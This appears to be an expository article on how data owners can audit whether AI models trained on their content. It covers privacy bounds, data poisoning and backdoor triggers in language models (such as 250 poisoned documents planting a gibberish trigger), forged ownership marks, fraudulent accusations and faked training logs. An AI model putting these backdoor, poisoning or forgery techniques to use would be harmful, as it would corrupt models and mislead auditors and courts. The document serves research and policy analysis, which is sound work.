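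Real tests often detect far fewer members than the limit allows. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with ε = 1 and ran a basic loss test at a false positive rate of 5%. The limit on the true positive rate was 13.6%, but the test reached 5.6%. The protection also reduced accuracy on the training data to 14% of what ordinary training achieved. With ε = 10, accuracy was 71% of the ordinary level. The formula then allows any true positive rate at this false positive rate, yet the test detected only 7.8% of members.

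This gap exists partly because the test is weak and partly because ε is an upper bound that depends on how carefully someone analyses the training. For the classifier with ε = 1, a cruder analysis of the same training gave ε = 125. An owner therefore can't conclude from a large published ε that a test would work.

The inequality also means that a test that succeeds too often disproves the guarantee. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses this argument to show that some computations can't be strongly private. An archive could use it to challenge a company's privacy claims. Suppose the archive picks one of a million codes at random and puts it in a single article. The company promises ε = 1 and δ = one in a million for its model, but the model ranks that code first. Even if the company trained on the article, the chance of this is at most about 3.7 in a million,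 so either the guarantee failed or the code appeared in more than one training example.

### From one article to forty thousand

If an owner supplied k examples, one can remove them one at a time and apply the guarantee at each step. The factor e^ε then becomes e^(kε). For ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, leaving out δ, the limits are:

| Examples from one owner | Highest possible true positive rate |
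|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | none (the formula gives 148%) |

A guarantee for single examples therefore does not ensure that a test on a large collection will fail, although the test may still fail because the noise weakens the signal from each article. Du and colleagues found that targeted backdoor marks on images stayed detectable even when differentially private training severely damaged the model.

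A trainer can protect whole collections by changing the definition so that D and D′ differ in everything that came from one owner. The limit of 2.7% would then apply to a test on all 40,000 articles together. A guarantee for single articles would need ε = 1/40,000 to give the same limit. Protecting whole collections generally takes more noise, and the trainer has to know which documents belong to the same owner. If fifty other newspapers reprinted the archive's report, the copies would count as those newspapers' data and could still leave a trace. A guarantee this strong would keep the archive's articles from leaking, but it would also stop the archive from proving that they were used. Any rules for outside audits must deal with this conflict.

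### The same limit on poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived the matching result for attackers. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost, which is zero when the model does exactly what the attacker wants and higher the further it is from that. J is the average cost over the randomness of training. If the attacker changes k items and δ is zero, then

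J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

To cut the average cost to a tenth of its original value, an attacker has to change at least ln(10)/ε items, which means 24 items for ε = 0.1 and three for ε = 1.

The same formula applies to an owner's test. If the cost is 1 when the test comes out negative and 0 when it comes out positive, the average cost is one minus the false positive rate for a model trained without the owner's data, and one minus the true positive rate for a model trained with it. With five marked articles, ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most 99.3%. This limit is below 100%, unlike the 148% from the other formula, but it is still too high to protect anyone. The calculation is the same whether the five articles carry a harmless mark or an attack.

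Ma and colleagues also attacked small private models. In one experiment, they altered records in a training set of 310 orthopaedic patient records so that a classifier with ε = 0.1 would label a group of ten abnormal cases as normal. The attack succeeded against two standard ways of adding the noise. Their attacks generally did more damage as they altered more items or raised ε, as the theory predicts, but less damage than the formula allows. They suggest that a better attack might get closer to the limit, or that an analysis of the particular training method would give a tighter limit.

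### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partitioned training limits influence without adding noise. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following procedure for classifiers:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of many groups. The formula uses only the example itself (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so an attacker can't move other people's examples between groups.
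2. The trainer trains a separate classifier on each group, with a fixed order and random seed so that the same group always produces the same classifier.
3. For each new picture, every classifier votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 34 of 50 classifiers label a photograph "football", 13 label it "flood" and three label it "election". Ten inserted photographs could at worst turn ten football votes into flood votes, and football would still win 24 to 23, but an eleventh could change the result. Altering a photograph counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only five altered photographs.

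Ten marked photographs can't change this answer if ten poisoned ones can't. The archive would get the same label whether or not the trainer used its ten photographs, so a test based only on labels can't use this query to tell which happened. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoor triggers, unless the trigger fools the classifiers even when none of their training data is poisoned.

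The guarantee covers few examples on harder tasks. The table shows how many insertions or deletions the method could tolerate while still guaranteeing the correct label for half of the test pictures:

| Task | Training pictures | Classifiers | Insertions or deletions tolerated | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
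| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More classifiers allow a larger winning margin, but each has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, 250 classifiers were so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank as well. Even with 50, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than a normal classifier's. Huang and colleagues, who designed Mendata, list this loss and the small number of examples the defence can tolerate among their reasons for preferring purification.

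*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples a trainer can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If that is true, partitioned training with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

An owner's mark could survive the vote in several ways. If an archive marked 500 pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10, each of the 50 groups would contain about ten of them. Each classifier would then train on the same share of marked pictures as a single classifier trained on the whole dataset, and most of them might learn the mark. If the service shows how many classifiers voted for each label, even ten marked photographs could visibly change the counts. The guarantee also depends on the winning margin for each picture. The classifiers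 would probably disagree more on the random-noise pictures that data taggants use as secret keys than on real photographs, so those votes would be easier to change.

### What 250 documents can do

Ordinary language models have no such limits on influence, and a small number of documents can change them noticeably. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

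The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data.

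They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also saw it in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This seems to conflict with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' largest runs, where a green-list watermark in 750 documents was undetectable after one training pass. The poisoned documents probably had more effect because they all taught the same conspicuous response to the same trigger. A green list spreads a faint preference over thousands of word combinations, so few of the documents reinforce one another. The hashes that Wei and colleagues detected in BLOOM also repeated a single fixed string.

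A publisher with 40,000 articles could therefore supply enough documents to leave a strong trace, even in a very large training set, if those documents all carried the same trigger and response. An individual with ten posts could not rely on this, since even 100 documents were too few. A publisher who copied the attack exactly would also have to publish pages of gibberish, which a quality filter might discard, and would be sabotaging the model. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of behaviours, so it is unclear how many documents it would take to teach a model a subtle, harmless response.

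The trace might also fade before an owner could test for it. In the German backdoor experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the response. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

A modest privacy guarantee would not reliably stop an attack of this size. Even with ε = 0.01 for each document, 250 documents could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^2.5, or about 12.

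### Tampering that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can also increase the influence of data that the poisoner doesn't control. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested whether a particular picture was in a classifier's training set by inserting copies of it with a wrong label before training. The copies train the classifier to label a photograph of a ship, for example, as something else. If the training set also contains the original with its correct label, that one example contradicts the copies and has an unusually large effect.

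The method works by widening the difference between a model trained with the original picture and one trained without it. Adding correctly labelled copies would narrow this difference, because the classifier would memorise the picture in both cases.

For one image of a ship, classifiers trained with the original were 99.99% to 100% confident in the correct label, and those trained without it were 99.98% to 100% confident. These ranges overlap too much for any test to separate them reliably. After the team added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% with the original and from 0% to 2.4% without it. Any value above 2.4% then indicated that the original was in the training set.

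On CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of each picture to the training data raised the likelihood ratio attack's true positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Detection improved most for the pictures that had been hardest to detect. With 16 copies, a single threshold for all pictures worked almost as well as a test that used 128 reference models.

An outside owner who tried this could easily make a false accusation, because the test assumes that the mislabelled copies reached the training set. A classifier trained on neither the copies nor the original would probably still label the ship correctly with more than 99% confidence. The owner would see a value far above 2.4% and wrongly conclude that the trainer had used the original.

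In experiments on text, the team hid a random six-digit number in a small language model's training data and tried to recover it by ranking all one million possibilities. When they placed the number after unusual text and repeated that text elsewhere followed by zeros, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. Numbers were easier to recover after computer code or random tokens than after ordinary sentences. An archive might therefore make a random string easier to detect by putting it after such text, without tampering with anyone else's data. The ranking test would remain valid because the string would still be random.

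Tramèr and colleagues expect differential privacy to prevent their attack because it limits the influence of every example, even in a poisoned training set. They tested a simpler substitute, capping each example's loss during training. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on individual pictures but left ordinary membership inference largely intact. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing and cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even at that setting, poisoning could triple the test's low success rate, so capping the loss does not replace the formal guarantee of differential privacy.

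### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

A trainer who discovers an attack may want to know which examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single input that the model got wrong because of poisoning. Their method also needs the model and its complete training data:

1. The trainer estimates how each training example affects the model's final layer and divides the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
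2. The trainer adjusts the model to forget one cluster, then checks the wrong answer again.
3. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster didn't cause it, and the trainer sets the cluster aside as innocent.
4. The trainer divides the remaining examples again and repeats the process until no innocent cluster is left to remove.

The clustering method examines groups of examples because a single poisoned example often has too little effect to measure. When Shan and colleagues estimated the influence of each example separately, both precision and recall were below 69% for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, that calculation was still unfinished after 15 days, while the clustering method took about two and a half hours.

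In each of six kinds of attack on image models and malware detectors, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It missed some poisoned examples in a backdoor attack that used real eyeglasses as the trigger, but these had contributed little to the attack. Removing them reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

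Shan and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to false accusations, and even a small error rate matters in a large dataset. In their ImageNet experiment, they poisoned 10% of about 1.28 million pictures. At 99.1% precision, the method would wrongly flag about 1,150 clean pictures as poisoned, some of which might belong to innocent contributors.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send only changes to the model. Because nobody holds all the data, the task is to find the malicious participants instead of the poisoned examples.

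Traceback is for a company that knows what is in its training set and wants to find the cause of a wrong answer, whereas an owner's test is for an archive that doesn't know whether the set contains its photographs. In a dispute, the company could simply search its data for them. Traceback could, however, help the company remove a backdoor mark. Once it noticed that a white square produced the label "football", it could find the marked photographs and, if it had kept records of where they came from, identify the archive. Traceback wouldn't help it find a green list or the cause of a slightly lower loss on the archive's articles, because neither gives the company a wrong answer to start from.

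## Forged marks and disputed results

An owner with a positive result still has to convince someone else, and the accused company has a strong reason to dispute it. Either side may be mistaken or dishonest. An owner can fake evidence against a company that never used the data, and a company that did use it can fake evidence that it trained on something else.

### A rival trigger

Suppose a company's classifier has learned the archive's white-square mark and labels almost anything with the square as "football". *Forging the Unforgeable* describes how the company could respond with a mark of its own:

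1. The company searches the archive's published photographs for the marked ones. Triggers often leave unusual fine detail in a picture. A detector that looks for it was 90% accurate for BadNets patches and at least 99% accurate for five other kinds of trigger.
2. The company runs the marked photographs through its own classifier to learn the target label.
3. It trains a clean classifier on the remaining photographs.
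4. It trains a small network to produce a new trigger, perhaps a striped border. The border has to make the accused classifier answer "football" as reliably as the square does, without affecting the clean classifier any differently.

The company then runs the archive's statistical test with the striped border, gets an equally low p-value, and says that the classifier carries the company's mark and not the archive's.

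The paper's theorem covers every backdoor mark that an owner verifies only from the model's answers. If two triggers produce the target label equally often on every picture, any statistic computed from the answers has the same distribution for both, so the test can't show whose trigger came first. The theorem nearly restates its assumption, so the experiments have to show that a company can find such a second trigger.

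The experiments used six kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, with 10% of the pictures marked. The original triggers produced the target label on 81% to 100% of pictures, and the forged ones on 87% to 100%. For a faint line on CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵³ with the original trigger and 10⁻¹²¹ with the forged one. On clean classifiers, both kinds gave p-values of 1, as a genuine mark should.

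The forged border doesn't explain why the classifier also reacts to the archive's square. A judge could ask the company for the training photographs that contain its border, and the company would have none unless it made some for the dispute. The forgery also works less well if the detector finds fewer than about 80% of the marked pictures, and the team tried it only on datasets with a single mark. But without dates, the judge still has two marks that pass the test.

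### Dating the mark

The archive can settle the order by depositing a cryptographic commitment before it publishes anything. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes the procedure for marks placed in models, and it works in the same way for marks in data. The archive computes

c = H(mark, key, s)

where H is a hash function and s is a long random number. It gives c to a timestamping service and keeps everything else secret. In a dispute it reveals the mark, the key and s, and the judge recomputes c and checks the date. Nobody can feasibly find a different mark with the same c, so the archive can't change its story. The random number keeps the mark secret in the meantime. Without it, someone could hash all billion nine-digit codes and see which one matches.

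The company's forged border depends on a classifier that it trained later, so it can't have an earlier date. The commitment also stops the archive from searching for a code that the model happens to rank first and claiming to have drawn it years ago.

Most datasets are just files shared through a link. *Forging the Unforgeable* attributes the rarity of timestamps on datasets to cost and complexity, but timestamping need not be expensive, since one hash can cover a list of 40,000 articles and their marks.

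The timestamping service has to be honest, however. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) warns that a server colluding with the owner can backdate a commitment, and that nobody could detect this from a single receipt. If receipts from several independent servers were required, all of them would have to collude to backdate it.

Once the archive reveals a mark, companies can filter it out, so the mark is no longer useful for later tests. The archive could commit to each mark separately and reveal only some of them, but someone else would have to choose those marks at random. Otherwise the archive could reveal only the ones that happened to give a positive result.

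### An accuser who plans ahead

A claim with a valid date can still be dishonest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied disputes over stolen models, in which an accuser shows a judge that the suspect model gives peculiar answers to a secret set of pictures. They found that the accuser could win against an innocent company even when required to commit to those pictures before the suspect model existed.

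The trick relies on adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. These often fool other classifiers too. The accuser trains a few classifiers on similar data, alters 100 pictures until all the classifiers give the wrong answers the accuser wants, and deposits the commitment. Any classifier that a company later trains for the same task is likely to give the same wrong answers for many of the pictures. Amazon's Rekognition service gave the accuser's answers on 68% of them, while the strictest threshold for any scheme of this kind was 59%. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the classifiers.

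The original version of dataset inference, which measures how far training pictures lie from the boundary between classes, was just as vulnerable. A test of Rekognition with unaltered photographs from a public collection of faces found no effect. When Liu and colleagues altered the photographs to lie further from the boundary, the effect was 99.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. A dishonest photo agency could alter its collection this way before publishing it, then accuse companies that had never downloaded any of the pictures.

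In *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine data-auditing methods against this kind of fraud. They tried five ways of framing an innocent model and 17 ways of hiding real use, and judged that none of the methods was reliable enough against both.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge should choose the secret pictures, or run the accuser's pictures on independently trained models and reject the claim if the test flags those models too. For a data audit, models released before the archive published the data would be convenient controls, since they can't have been trained on it. An accuser could tailor the pictures so that the test doesn't flag known control models, so the judge should keep some of the controls private. With random codes, a trusted third party could draw them, so that an owner couldn't choose a code that is easy for every model. None of this helps with dataset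 inference if the owner has altered the collection. The company could also train its classifier to resist adversarial examples. In one experiment this cut the accuser's success from 94% to 33%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 86% to 83%.

### Copies and several owners

A commitment dates a mark, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text. A website could copy the archive's reports, add its own random string, deposit a commitment and publish the copies. If a company trained on those copies, the website's test would correctly come out positive, although the website has no right to the text. If the archive never deposited a commitment, the website might even have the earlier date.

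Several owners can also truthfully claim that the same model trained on their data. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, each with its own string, a model may test positive for many of the strings. Each positive result shows that the model trained on that newspaper's copy, but not whether the newspaper or the agency can object. Some image marks are unreliable when several owners mark their data, because a model trained on other owners' marks can react to a mark that was not in its training data, as Ren and colleagues found.

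*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on marks in models that process network data, proposes rules for judging rival claims. An auditor may report that the evidence favours one claimant only if that claimant alone has a valid commitment and passes the test it specified. If several claimants pass, the result is inconclusive, even if one has an earlier date.

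### Near neighbours

An honest owner can wrongly conclude that a company trained on their data when it trained on something similar. Rezaei and Liu examined this for image classifiers. They took the pictures that membership tests most confidently identified as training data, then found the most similar pictures of the same class in another public collection that the classifier had not trained on.

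The tests flagged these neighbours far more often than ordinary unseen pictures. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the false positive rate of the likelihood ratio attack rose from 0.034% to about 1%. The rate for another test, which compares a picture's loss with its average loss in models trained without it, rose from 0.003% to about 5%. When the researchers slightly altered unseen pictures to bring the network's internal representations of them closer to those of training pictures, the rate rose more than 5,000-fold in the worst case. These classifiers had memorised a great deal (the first labelled 97% of its training pictures correctly but only 58% of new ones), so the effect may be weaker in models that memorise less.

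Forensic firearms examination had a similar problem. In older studies, the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the candidates, and examiners' false positive rate was 0.02%. In a later study, where the right gun could be missing, the rate was 1.5%.

The risk for the archive is greatest with syndicated and widely quoted articles. If a company licensed a report from a news agency, its model will have a low loss on the archive's reprint even if the company never visited the archive's site. Lightly edited reprints are harder to predict, because small edits can also make a test miss real training. The archive should leave agency copy out of a passive test, or claim only that the company trained on the text in some form.

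A company can use these errors in its defence without knowing how the owner's test works. In the trial that Rezaei and Liu imagine, the judge gives the company the list of records that the owner says it used. The company collects similar records that it can't have used, for instance because they appeared after the model was finished. The judge runs the owner's test on them and dismisses the case if the test flags far more of them than the owner's stated error rate allows.

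This defence would be much weaker against the two-version method, in which a coin flip decides which version of an article the archive publishes. The unpublished version closely resembles the published one, so training on similar text should lower the loss on both about equally.

### A training log as an alibi

A company can also respond with records of its training. Models learn in small steps, each using a batch of examples, and the company can log the weights and the batch at every step. An outsider can then repeat a step and check that it produces the next set of weights. If every step passes this check and the archive's photograph is in none of the batches, the company seems to have shown that it didn't train on the photograph.

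*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a company that did use the photograph could produce such a log. In this method, called data forging, the company draws 200 batches without the photograph for each batch that contains it, and substitutes the one that would change the weights most similarly. The resulting log describes how almost the same model could plausibly have been trained without the photograph.

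Kong and colleagues reported valid alibis for at least 98.8% of the pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They counted an alibi as valid if the forged model was close to the real one and membership tests gave the same results on both.

The method fails for unusual examples, because no other batch has the same effect. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, one example x with the label y changes the weights w in proportion to

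(sigmoid(w·x) − y) · x

Here sigmoid(w·x) is the predicted probability of the label 1. The change in the weights is always a multiple of x. If x has a feature that no other example has, only x can move the weight for that feature, so other examples cannot replace it. Marks that owners choose to be unlike anything else in the data may therefore be harder to explain away than ordinary articles, although Kong and colleagues did not test marks.

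Whether a forged log fools an outsider depends on how closely the outsider checks it. Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this noise on four small models and compared it with the errors that forging leaves. At standard precision, repeating a step on the same type of processor changed the weights by a total distance of at most about 10⁻⁶. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the noise.

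Replacing a single example is harder to detect. The error was sometimes only about ten times the noise, and with bfloat16, a less precise number format, it could be about the same size as the noise. But the forger has to replace the example every time it appears, and errors tend to be larger early in training, so a large error in one step can reveal the forgery. Forgery might be easier for a language model that makes only one pass over its data, since an article would appear in just one step, but hiding 40,000 articles would mean forging many steps.

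An outsider who sets the limit too strictly will reject honest logs. Suliman and colleagues found noise of about 10⁻⁸ for a small digit classifier on one graphics processor, but an honest log from a different processor could differ by up to 10⁻⁶. If the outsider has the original hardware, software and random seeds, and turns off the setting that varies the order of additions, the difference falls to zero, so any discrepancy is suspicious.

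These checks need a complete log, which takes an enormous amount of storage for a large model, and the largest model in the study had under six million parameters. A genuine log can also mislead. If a company had another model paraphrase the archive's articles and trained on the paraphrases, the log would contain none of the originals. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a related problem, which it also calls data forging. A company chooses training data so that its model does well on an auditor's test set and badly elsewhere, then provides a valid cryptographic proof that it trained on that data.

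### What a credible audit report would contain

A report that could stand up to these objections would include the following:

1. **The claim.** The owner states which files it is asking about and what it has licensed to others. It also says whether it is claiming that the company used its own copy, the same text from any source, or something similar. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about generated images, recommends recording the claimant, the relationship under test and any permissions.
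2. **The commitment.** It predates publication, carries receipts from more than one timestamping service, and covers the marks, the unused alternatives and the way the owner made the random draw.
3. **The test, fixed in advance.** The same commitment specifies the score, the threshold, the number of queries, the rule for stopping early and the method for calculating the false positive rate.
4. **Every model and test tried.** The owner lists them all, so that a reader can correct the p-values for the number of attempts.
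5. **Controls.** The owner runs the same test on models that can't have used the data and, for a passive test, on similar texts that the suspect model can't have seen.
6. **The raw queries and answers.** They include the dates, settings and exact model version, so that the company can repeat the test. The owner should save them at the time, because a commercial service may change or withdraw the model before anyone else can check.
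7. **The company's reply and the limits of the result.** The company gets a chance to produce logs, licences or counterexamples. The report allows for an inconclusive result, and it does not treat a failed test as proof that the company left the data out.

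## What the law gives owners who suspect use

Courts have so far learned what a model was trained on from the company's records, from its admissions, or from long passages the model reproduced. An owner with no such evidence has to get it from the company, and the law gives little help before a lawsuit begins. The EU and California require companies to describe their datasets but not to list individual works. Bills in France and the United States would help owners more, and either could make statistical tests useful in practice.

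| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the trainer must disclose | What the owner must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | In force | A public summary with the main datasets and largest web domains | Nothing |
| French presumption of use | Passed by the Senate, awaiting a vote in the National Assembly | Nothing in advance, but it has to disprove use in court | An indication that makes use plausible |
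| US TRAIN Act | Proposed | The owner's works found in the training data, or records identifying them | A sworn good-faith belief |
| California's AB 2013 | In force | A public, high-level description of the datasets | Nothing |

### The European summary

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. AI companies rely on this exception for training. It doesn't apply if the owner has reserved the right to mine the works, which on the web requires a machine-readable notice. A dispute can therefore depend on whether a company copied the archive's articles before the archive posted a notice, as well as on whether it used them.

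Unlike a membership score, a random code can show that pages were copied after a given date. The archive could start printing a new code under its articles on the day it posts its notice. If a model later ranks that code first among thousands of alternatives, someone copied the marked pages after the notice went up.

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, one purpose is to help copyright owners enforce their rights. The preamble also protects trade secrets and describes a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Owners find the result disappointing, according to the French parliamentary report *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), because the European Commission's template, published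 in July 2025, calls for only the top 10% of the web domains a company scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

A large company that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, and a small one would list 1,000. The archive's domain might well be on the longer list. Its listing would show that the company took something from the site, but not which of the 40,000 articles it took or whether they were kept after filtering. If the domain is missing, the company may have scraped it lightly or not at all. It may also have found the archive's reports on other newspapers' sites, which would appear under those newspapers' domains.

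The summary can still make a test more informative. In the earlier example, server logs put the probability of training at 50% before the archive ran any test, and a domain listed in the summary could support a similar estimate. But the archive would still need other evidence that any particular article was used.

In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for full disclosure of training data. If a company doesn't disclose its data, the Parliament wants courts to presume that the company used the owner's work unless the company proves otherwise. The resolution is not law, and Maurel expects any revision of the EU rules to take three to five years.

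### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court shows what can happen to a claim without evidence of training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google trained the Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

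Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He found nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so he treated the training questions as hypothetical and advised the Court not to answer them. But he accepted that the chatbot presumably used the articles in its answers, and he considered the questions about that use relevant.

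The difference comes partly from how the chatbot works. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). A chatbot that does this can summarise or quote an article that its model never trained on.

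A random code under an article protects against false accusations only if the model has no way to get the code other than training. If a chatbot opens the page and repeats the code, the test has detected retrieval. To test a model through a chatbot, the archive would have to turn web search off, or use an interface without it, and record that it did so.

At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of the model memorising text. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems can't completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. A convincing extraction test might have provided that evidence. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference to the Court "factually murky".

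Better evidence of training would not have been enough, because Szpunar gives a second reason for setting the training questions aside. The publisher relies on a special EU right over the online use of press publications, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. An owner who relies on ordinary copyright in the articles would not face that objection.

He also discusses training in case the judges want to address it, though he describes some of these views as provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works, and he considers whether EU law can apply to training done outside the EU. Tests of a model's behaviour can't help with that question, because the behaviour doesn't show where the training took place.

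The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026). In June, Maurel expected a judgment early in 2027, but the opinion then arrived two months later than Maurel had expected.

### The French presumption

Under the French bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made that use plausible. This indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could then prove that it hadn't used the work. The rule would also apply to cases already under way.

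The presumption covers use, not infringement. A provider could admit the use and produce a licence, and a court would still have to decide whether an exception, such as the one for text and data mining, applied. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French parliament on bills, saw no constitutional obstacle and considered rules of evidence a matter for each EU country.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026 (LexisNexis, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition*). The National Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June. On 18 November, the committee backed a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos : l'amendement de compromis voté en commission*). The next day, the sitting ended before the deputies reached the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée*).

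The compromise could delay the bill, because any changes by the Assembly would send it back to the Senate. Maurel, who steered the bill through the committee in June, argued then that only an unchanged text could become law before parliament breaks for the 2027 presidential election.

Supporters argue that a company knows what training data it collected, while an author usually has no way to find out, so making the author prove use protects the companies that disclose least. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who backs the bill, told the committee that a provider could defeat the presumption by keeping a register of its training data. Maurel hopes that the prospect of having to disprove use will push companies to buy licences before anyone sues.

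Opponents of the bill, such as the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni, reply that nobody can prove a given work was not used. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Rudoni calls such proof impossible "among billions of parameters" and expects the bill to encourage speculative lawsuits. He also points out that an owner can already ask a court to appoint an expert, and sees no need for a presumption of use if an expert can settle the matter.

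The objection about parameters is weaker than it sounds, because a company would search its stored training data, not the model's weights. A computer can search even a very large collection for an article's exact text. Reworded copies are harder to find, and it is harder still to convince a judge that the collection is complete. Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supports the bill with reservations, warned that a provider could hand over a partial or cleaned-up dataset. A company that had deleted its data in good faith would also be in a difficult position.

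In June, the committee rejected several amendments that would have narrowed the presumption. In one of them, *Amendement N° AC9*, Bothorel (2026) proposed exempting any provider that meets the AI Act's transparency duties. He argued that France shouldn't add a burden of proof for companies that already comply with EU law. But a company can comply by publishing a list of its largest domains, so the archive would have lost the presumption without learning whether the company used any of its articles.

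A stricter version, Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC6*, would have required an owner to meet three conditions together. The work had to resemble the declared or identifiable training data, the system had to be able to reproduce characteristic parts of it, and the provider had to lack documents showing that it had excluded the work. Most owners would fail the second condition, since models never reproduce most of what they train on. Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC8* (2026) would have limited the presumption to owners who had already reserved their rights.

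In *Amendement N°AC15*, Thevenot (2026) wanted the presumption of use to require a set of serious and concordant indications instead of a single one. She feared that requiring only one would encourage unfounded lawsuits. Maurel answered that her version would make creators prove what the presumption was meant to help them establish.

### Would a membership score count as an indication?

A membership score could probably count as an indication under the bill. The bill doesn't define the term, but Maurel's examples include expert technical evidence about how a model works, and memorisation of a work. A membership score is technical evidence that a model may have memorised something. No court has had to decide this, and a judge would still have to find that the score made use plausible.

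The weight a judge should give a score depends on the test's false positive rate and on the other evidence. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability that a provider used an article at 10%. A positive result from a test with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5% raises that probability to 47%, which a judge might well call plausible. If the false positive rate is actually 30%, the probability rises only to 13%. An owner usually can't establish the false positive rate for unmarked text but can calculate it for a test based on a random draw, so a positive result from such a test would be a much stronger indication.

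A low threshold also gives owners a reason to test many models, because any positive result that occurs by chance could force an innocent provider to prove that it didn't use the articles. A judge should therefore ask the owner for a list of every model tested.

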